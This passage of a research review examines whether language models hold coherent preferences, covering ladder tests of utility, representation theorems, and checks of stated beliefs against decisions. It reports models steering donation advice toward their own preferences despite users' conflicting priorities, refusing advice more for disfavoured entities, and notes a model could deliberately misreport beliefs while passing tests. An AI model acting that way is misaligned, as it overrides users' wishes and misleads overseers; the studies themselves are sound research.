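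| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than Mini in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They have not tested this explanation.

Results outside the GPT-5.4 family were less uniform. Reasoning raised the share from 76.0% to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 and from 71.9% to 74.0% for Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. The GPT-5.4 models had a limit of 150 to 200 output tokens when reasoning, compared with 3,000 for the others, so effect sizes are not directly comparable between the two groups.

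#### What a monotone curve can hide

A model that always picked the first option listed would choose the ladder's outcome in exactly half the comparisons at every tier, so all its curves would be flat and would pass. A curve would also be flat and pass if a model chose the ladder's outcome over a given statement at every tier, even the worst.

Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this. With reasoning, it had the highest share of monotone curves, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% were monotone without one. Some of these flat curves may be reasonable, since a model should still prefer saving a life to getting a slightly better kayak.

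A falling curve can be consistent with the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Suppose an outside statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Tier 4 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, while tier 5 has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 3.5. Tier 4 beats the statement 84% of the time, but tier 5 does so only 73% of the time, because its utility varies more. Under this model, however, raising the mean can never turn a majority win into a majority loss. A drop from 84% to 73% is therefore much weaker evidence of incoherence than a drop from 60% to 40%, but each counts as one failed curve.

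#### Sampling noise

Sampling noise alone could produce many failures when curves are gradual. Ajayi and colleagues give win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a passing curve. If these were the true probabilities and each tier received 20 independent answers, the observed curve would fail more than half the time.

Their answers were not independent in this way, though. At a temperature of 0, a model without reasoning usually gives the same answer to an identical prompt, so 20 trials may add little information beyond one answer in each order. The researchers also report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1. Sampling noise therefore probably explains fewer of the failures than this calculation suggests. The appendix describes a resampling check for noise, but the paper gives no results from it.

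The trend metrics show that most failures were local departures from an overall pattern. The best-fitting monotone curve explained an average of 93.2% of the variation in win rates, though that curve could be falling as well as rising. On average, 77.2% of the curves had a significant upward trend. That share may be too high because the significance test treats repeated answers to the same prompt as independent.

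A prediction test avoids this problem by keeping all the answers for a pair in the same set, either the fitting data or the test data. The score is how often the fitted model gives a higher probability of choosing the ladder's outcome to a random trial in which the language model chose it than to a random trial in which it did not. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the tiers, so the language models were clearly responding to the improvements.

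The pass rule also turns a low reversal rate into a high failure rate. If reversals occurred independently, a 14% chance of one at each of the six steps between tiers would leave only about 41% of curves monotone, which is the figure for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

The most extreme case is the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict the next word. Just 10.1% of its curves were monotone. Many small dips are a more likely explanation than the strong trend in the wrong direction that the researchers cite in the appendix, because 87.4% of the curves had a significant upward trend. The researchers scored this model from its token probabilities, which may have produced fewer exact ties.

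#### Flawed ladders

The audit used GPT-5.5 as a judge and kept only ladders that passed three checks:

- The judge had to prefer the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, which 123 of the 146 candidate ladders achieved.
- It had to put all seven tiers in the intended order when it saw them together, which it did for 109 ladders.
- It assessed ten times whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed at every step, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive.

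Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders, so at least 91 of the final 100 lack clear evidence that every step is clean. They acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may be too similar for models to distinguish. If two tiers are practically equal in value, a small difference in wording could determine which has the higher win rate.

The tested models agreed with the intended order when they compared tiers directly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the higher tier 99.0% of the time, so disagreement about which version is better cannot explain most of its failures. However, even a tiny improvement is easy to see when the two versions are side by side. When the model compares a version with an unrelated statement, the same improvement may matter less than a change in length or tone. If so, the failures show that the model is sensitive to wording, which is a real inconsistency but a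 milder one than having no stable values.

Flawed ladders also cannot easily explain why scores on the same ladders ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Such ladders are a bigger problem for the comparison between topics. Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest monotone curves for religion and personal freedom, and the most for life and species. They take this as evidence against random imprecision and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the final set has only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so a single bad ladder could account for much of the difference.

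### The dispute over emergent coherence

The evidence for coherence is strongest when models compare options directly:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Triples from a fixed list of 500 outcomes | Cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models |
| Tak and colleagues | Choices about money and moral dilemmas | Better compliance with the four axioms when models reason |
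| Ajayi and colleagues | Tiers of the same ladder against each other | Models choose the higher tier 90.8% to 99.4% of the time |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Each tier against 30 outside statements | 10.1% to 80.1% of curves are monotone |

Mazeika and colleagues infer that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". If a model merely repeated scattered biases from its training data, they argue, one utility function should not predict so many of its choices, and the fit should not improve with capability. They also found that models' utilities become more alike as capability increases, and suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason.

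Ajayi and colleagues reply that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices is weak evidence. They argue that coherent values should also predict what a model will choose when the reasons for an option become stronger. They describe the current pattern as "inherited distributional regularity" and recommend scepticism until models produce nearly 100% monotone curves on every kind of topic.

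Both sets of findings can be correct. The Thurstonian fit gives each outcome its own mean and variance, so it does not restrict how the utility of an excellent generator relates to that of a poor one. The ladder test does, and a whole curve fails if a single step goes the wrong way. The model that prefers longer descriptions would do extremely well on the fixed list, but its win rate on the ladders could fall whenever a better version had a shorter description.

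The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than either paper draws. Large models have a fairly stable ranking of the outcomes on the fixed list, but small changes to those outcomes can alter their choices in ways inconsistent with a stable valuation. Requiring nearly 100% monotone curves is too strict for an agent whose choices include some noise, as the example of the gradual curve shows.

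The disagreement about capability is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues compared many models across a wide range of MMLU scores, whereas the main evidence against their finding comes from three sizes of GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues concede that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders on which it scored highest, which may have given it an advantage.

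Researchers could compare the ladder data more directly with the fixed list by counting ordinary cycles, in which a model prefers tier 5 to tier 4 and tier 4 to an outside statement, but prefers that statement to tier 5. The rate of cycles on the fixed list is below 1%. The rate may still be higher on the ladders, because neighbouring tiers are close in value.

No one appears to have published a replication of Mazeika and colleagues' full procedure on models released in the second half of 2026. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* later tested whether models' choices fit a stable utility and found that their preferences depend on how the options are presented. It does not show whether newer models rank the 500 outcomes more consistently than GPT-4o did.

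## Whether a fitted utility and stated beliefs explain the agent's behaviour

Even if a language model's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, on the ladders as well as the fixed list, the fitted numbers might not describe what the model believes or wants, because other numbers can fit the same choices equally well. The fit might also fail to predict what the model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

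### State-dependent utility

Suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and has utility √x for x dollars in either weather. We can also describe this agent as giving rain a probability of 0.25 and dry weather 0.75, with utility 2√x in rain and (2/3)√x in dry weather. Every act keeps the same expected utility, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5.

| Act | Dollars in rain | Dollars if dry | Expected utility with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected utility with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 |
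|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain bet | 100 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Dry bet | 0 | 100 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.75 × 6.67 = 5 |
| Sure 36 | 36 | 36 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 |

No choice between such acts can show which description is correct. The same trick works for any probabilities Q that give every relevant state a positive value, because

$$P(s)\,u(x)=Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x)\right].$$

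An agent's choices determine only the product of probability and utility in each state. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability because it considers only utility functions that are the same in every state. Choices that satisfy his axiom P3 can also be described using different probabilities and a utility function that varies between states, so the unique probability depends on a convention about utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, who arguably include people.

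The convention makes no difference to predictions about weather bets, but it matters if someone wants to use the probability for another purpose. Suppose a medical model is indifferent between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out. If its probability for the disease is 0.5, its utilities must make a missed case as bad as a false alarm, whereas a probability of 0.25 would make a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who disliked the model's decisions would not know whether to correct its probabilities or its utilities.

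One solution is to ask the model for its probabilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al.) combines a model's stated probabilities with its choices to find the utility function that best explains those choices. However, this function describes the model's priorities only if the model acts on the probabilities it states.

### From a representation to beliefs and desires

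Some philosophers have used representation theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If they do, some probability function and utility function represent them as maximising expected utility.
3. No rival representation fits those preferences equally well.
4. If an agent has such a representation and no rival fits equally well, the two functions are its actual degrees of belief and utilities.

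Premise 2 is the theorem, so the dispute is about the other premises. Premise 1 is an empirical claim that people and language models both often violate.

State-dependent utility is one objection to premise 3. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raises another. Unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, let B(s) = 1 + 9P(s), so that degrees of belief run from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. An agent that maximises

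$$\sum_s \frac{B(s)-1}{9}\,u(x_s)$$

ranks all acts exactly as the expected-utility maximiser does. But if rain and dry weather are equally likely, each has a B-value of 5.5, and the two add up to 11 rather than 10.

B seems to change only the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, since the formula immediately undoes the change of scale. This explanation is less convincing for the two descriptions of the weather agent, because the agent considers rain as likely as dry weather in only one of them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two representations are different psychological models and when they are notational variants.

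#### The bank machine and Holmes

Meacham and Weisberg mainly attack premise 4. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences stay the same, so although he now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do so, he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which no longer describe his state of mind.

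Someone might object that this state of mind is impossible because beliefs and desires are too closely tied to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection relies on an assumption that isn't part of the theorem. If the assumption is empirical, they argue, the evidence is against it. Beliefs also affect emotions such as fear, and emotions can interfere with action. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. People also give in to temptations that they know are bad for them, which looks like a failure to maximise expected utility. If the assumption is non-empirical, Meacham and Weisberg argue, the resulting view is uninteresting. For instance, a tester could define "belief" as whatever the theorem returns, but this would not show that the word still has its ordinary meaning.

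Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) challenges the link between preferences and beliefs with the example of a Zen monk who has beliefs about the world but is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk violates Savage's P5, so the theorem assigns him no probabilities, although he seems to have degrees of belief. Eriksson and Hájek propose treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in terms of preferences.

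#### The interpretivist reply

Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be well described as having them. Donald Davidson, who helped run the Stanford utility experiment, later defended a view of this kind, as did David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. On this view, the best overall interpretation of an agent cannot be wrong about what the agent believes.

The bank machine is not a serious problem for interpretivists, because describing it as a hard-working teller adds nothing to a description of its program and fails as soon as a customer asks for directions. Holmes is a harder case. If interpretivists say that his new beliefs would show up in what he says, expects and fears, then the correct interpretation depends on more than his preferences between acts, and the representation theorem alone does not settle it. They could instead insist that only preferences count and deny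 that Holmes's beliefs have changed. That protects premise 4 but makes it difficult to explain why he now says that the plan will endanger Adler.

Interpretivists also face the problem of non-uniqueness. If several descriptions of the agent fit all the evidence equally well, interpretivists must either prefer one for another reason, such as simplicity, or accept that the agent has no determinate probability for rain.

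Meacham and Weisberg note that even anti-realists, who do not regard degrees of belief as real mental states, think empirical research should decide which theoretical entities to use. However, the evidence about fear and temptation comes from people and may not apply to a trained model. Whether a model's stated beliefs and fitted utilities help to explain its behaviour is a separate empirical question, which researchers have begun to investigate by comparing what models do in different tasks.

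### Comparing stated beliefs with decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a revised version of Yamin and colleagues' study of medical diagnosis, proves under what conditions a model's decisions are compatible with the probabilities it states.

Let x be the evidence about a patient, and let θ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. If the model's belief after seeing x is b, the expected utility of action a is

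$$b\,u(a,1)+(1-b)\,u(a,0).$$

Yamin and colleagues allow for a model that does not always choose the best action. They assume only that its choice probabilities maximise average expected utility minus a penalty that depends solely on those probabilities. This covers softmax choice, every random utility model, and agents that trade off utility against staying close to a default policy.

The evidence affects the model's choice only through b. Two patients with the same b therefore have the same probability of receiving each diagnosis, which we can write as $q_a(b)$. The model never sees θ, so

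$$\Pr(a\mid x,\theta)=q_a(b).$$

Averaging over all patients with the same b gives

$$\Pr(a\mid b,\theta)=q_a(b)=\Pr(a\mid b).$$

A sick patient and a healthy patient with the same b are therefore equally likely to receive any given diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, Pr(θ | a, b) = Pr(θ | b), so the action does not help predict the patient's condition once b is known. If the stated probability is the model's belief, this equation must also hold with the stated probability in place of b.

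In the earlier example, 24 of the 40 patients the model diagnosed were ill. If the model had acted on its stated 30%, only about 12 of them would have been ill, because 30 of the 100 patients were. The test works even if the stated probability is inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients had been ill, a model acting on its stated 30% would still be expected to diagnose ill patients at the overall rate, or about 20 of the 40.

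The test allows utility to depend on the patient's condition, so it covers agents with state-dependent utilities. It does not allow utility to depend on the evidence as well, because a version of Shah's construction would then fit any behaviour without using any beliefs about the patient.

#### Results by model and task

Yamin and colleagues used records of patients tested for structural heart disease or diabetes, and simulated cases of children with fever or persistent crying. The simulations came from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

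The table shows how much the error in predicting a patient's condition fell when the researchers added the model's action to its stated probability. The figures are percentages, and an asterisk means the 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4* | 9.9* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
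| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9* | −3.5 | 11.1* |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9* | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1* |

A more sensitive statistical test found extra information in the actions for all 16 combinations of model and task, even after the probabilities were corrected for miscalibration. But the information clearly improved prediction in only half of them. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair for the averages, which are about 5% to 6% for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama, but not for the heart-disease task, where the action reduced the error by 22% for DeepSeek R1.

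A model can fail this test without misreporting its beliefs. It states a probability in one context and acts in another, and sampling may lead it to slightly different conclusions each time. The action then gives the tester information about a second estimate from the same evidence, which can improve the prediction even if the model always acts on the probability it would have stated in that context. Rounding the stated probability to the nearest 10% could have the same effect. Averaging repeated reports would reduce the effect of sampling, but not of rounding.

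#### Whether actions follow the stated probability

A model's stated probabilities should also guide its actions. The revised version of this test allows three actions without assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It tries to assign each action a number between 0 and 1 for how much more useful the action is when the patient has the condition. The average number for the model's chosen actions should rise with its stated probability that the patient has the condition.

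For example, suppose these numbers are 0 for ruling the condition out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. When the model gives a patient a probability of about 10%, it rules the condition out 80% of the time and defers 20%, for an average of 0.1. At about 60%, it rules the condition out 10% of the time, defers 40% and diagnoses it 50%, for an average of 0.7. The average therefore rises with the probability, as it should.

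In nine of the 16 combinations, the confidence interval indicated a strict rise. In six, the results were consistent with either a rise or no change between some neighbouring probability levels. The remaining combination, Llama's decisions about children with fever, violated the condition slightly. No model showed a clear strict rise on the diabetes task.

Yamin and colleagues prove that some agent of the kind they describe could believe the stated probabilities and produce the same data exactly when these two conditions hold. If a model passes both tests, a tester can reject its stated beliefs only by collecting different data or assuming more about its utilities.

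Passing both tests does not show that the model's stated probabilities match its beliefs. Suppose a model always states odds that are one third of the odds it acts on, reporting 0.25 when it believes 0.5. Patients with the same report still have the same underlying probability, and higher reports still go with higher beliefs, so the model passes. Its decisions look like those of a model that believes its reports but considers missed cases three times as bad as this model does. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

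They also tested whether the models' stated probabilities stayed the same when the prompt said the answers would be scored for accuracy. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers changed about as much as when the same prompt was repeated. Llama's answers changed much more. This is a limited check of Savage's P4, since it compares two reports rather than two decisions.

Beliefs can guide action without being coherent. Yamin and colleagues compared each stated probability with the weighted average of the probabilities for subgroups of patients. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the data, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this comparison.

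### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

Fitted utilities can be tested similarly, on behaviour other than the choices used to estimate them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined whether models write better when good work would lead to an outcome they prefer.

Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, make pairwise choices between outcomes. There were four types of outcome: saving the lives of followers of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and political policies. They fitted a separate Thurstonian utility function for each model and type of outcome. The 28 functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

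The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical.

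Three language-model judges compared the two entries in each pair without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority vote decided the winner. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of untied comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome.

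Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Entry counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal for effort | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer or translator | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

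The appeal for effort improved quality significantly in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The appeal also made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer. The promised outcomes had no comparable effect on the features that the appeal changed.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger gap in fitted utility between the two outcomes did not lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. A preferred outcome also did no better than the standard prompt from the effort experiment, which promised funding for a children's hospital. The appeal for effort had easily improved on that prompt.

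#### What the null result shows

An agent can prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it. Suppose effort e gives an agent a probability W(e) of winning and costs it c(e). An expected-utility maximiser chooses e to maximise

$$W(e)\,[u(\text{outcome})-u(\text{nothing})]-c(e).$$

Pairwise choices between outcomes don't measure the disutility of effort. If effort had no disutility, the agent would do its best for any outcome it considered better than nothing. The less preferred of two outcomes may still save lives, so the agent could do equally good work for both. The effort experiment counts against this explanation, because the models were evidently not doing their best before the appeal.

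The models may also have given the promise little weight. A model might treat the sponsor as part of a fictional competition, or doubt that a better entry would change who won. Models wrote worse entries when the cause was harmful, which shows that they do respond to some of the outcomes in a prompt. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse entries could reflect that training rather than a belief that the sponsor would pay.

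Alternatively, the models' effort may depend on what the user asks for, while their preferences affect only their choices between outcomes. A professional translator might care which charity a client supports and still translate equally well for every client. This experiment would not detect such a translator's preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences measured in this way do not act as incentives. There is good evidence that any average effect is much smaller than the effect of asking for effort, but the interval does not rule out a small one. They also suggest that an apparently misaligned preference is not necessarily a safety concern. This may be true of a preference that affects only hypothetical choices, but preferences can affect what users receive in other ways.

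### Advice, refusals and games

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' preferences predict the advice they give. The researchers tested five unnamed frontier models with 72 entities that could receive donations. Rankings based on each model's pairwise choices had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings it gave directly.

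In separate queries, a user asked which of two entities to support. The models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their own preferences, although the pairwise prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

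Asking which of two entities a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, so the high correlations are not surprising. A harder test is whether the advice changes with the user's priorities. In the abstract of a later version, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the models' preferences, and report that all five models still gave advice aligned with their own preferences.

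All five models also refused to give donation advice more often when the choice involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83, although refusals are further removed from the original questions. Three models gave different reasons depending on the entities involved. They described donating as a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals for the entities they liked most, but only 51% to 61% for those they liked least, where they appealed to neutrality more often. These results are correlations, so preferences may not have caused the refusals. For example, training a model to be cautious about controversial organisations could both lower those organisations' rankings and increase refusals.

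Preferences had little effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues tested the models on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for an entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but by less than one percentage point. A third was less accurate when it preferred the entity, but this result was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The remaining two showed no significant relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required web searches, programming or finding security flaws. They compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities on these tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

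This pattern and the writing experiment suggest that the fitted preferences predict which entity the model selects better than they predict how much effort it makes. Recommending an entity requires the model to select one, much as the original questions did. Answering a factual question correctly does not, and training to be helpful may outweigh any preference about who benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also consider that the preferences may be associations learned from training data and too shallow to affect performance.

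Preferences can also change with the kind of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard questionnaires with those estimated from strategic games. Every model gave a high weight to environmental outcomes in the questionnaires, but the weights that best explained the same models' play in the games were much lower. The models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff in the games. The weight they gave to inequality was close to zero in both settings.

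Part of this gap could arise because a player's best move depends on what it expects the other player to do. A model that cares about its partner but expects the partner to act selfishly may choose the same move as a model that doesn't care. To tell these models apart, a tester could ask the model, in a fresh context, to predict the other player's move, then check whether the model's own moves contain information that the prediction leaves out.
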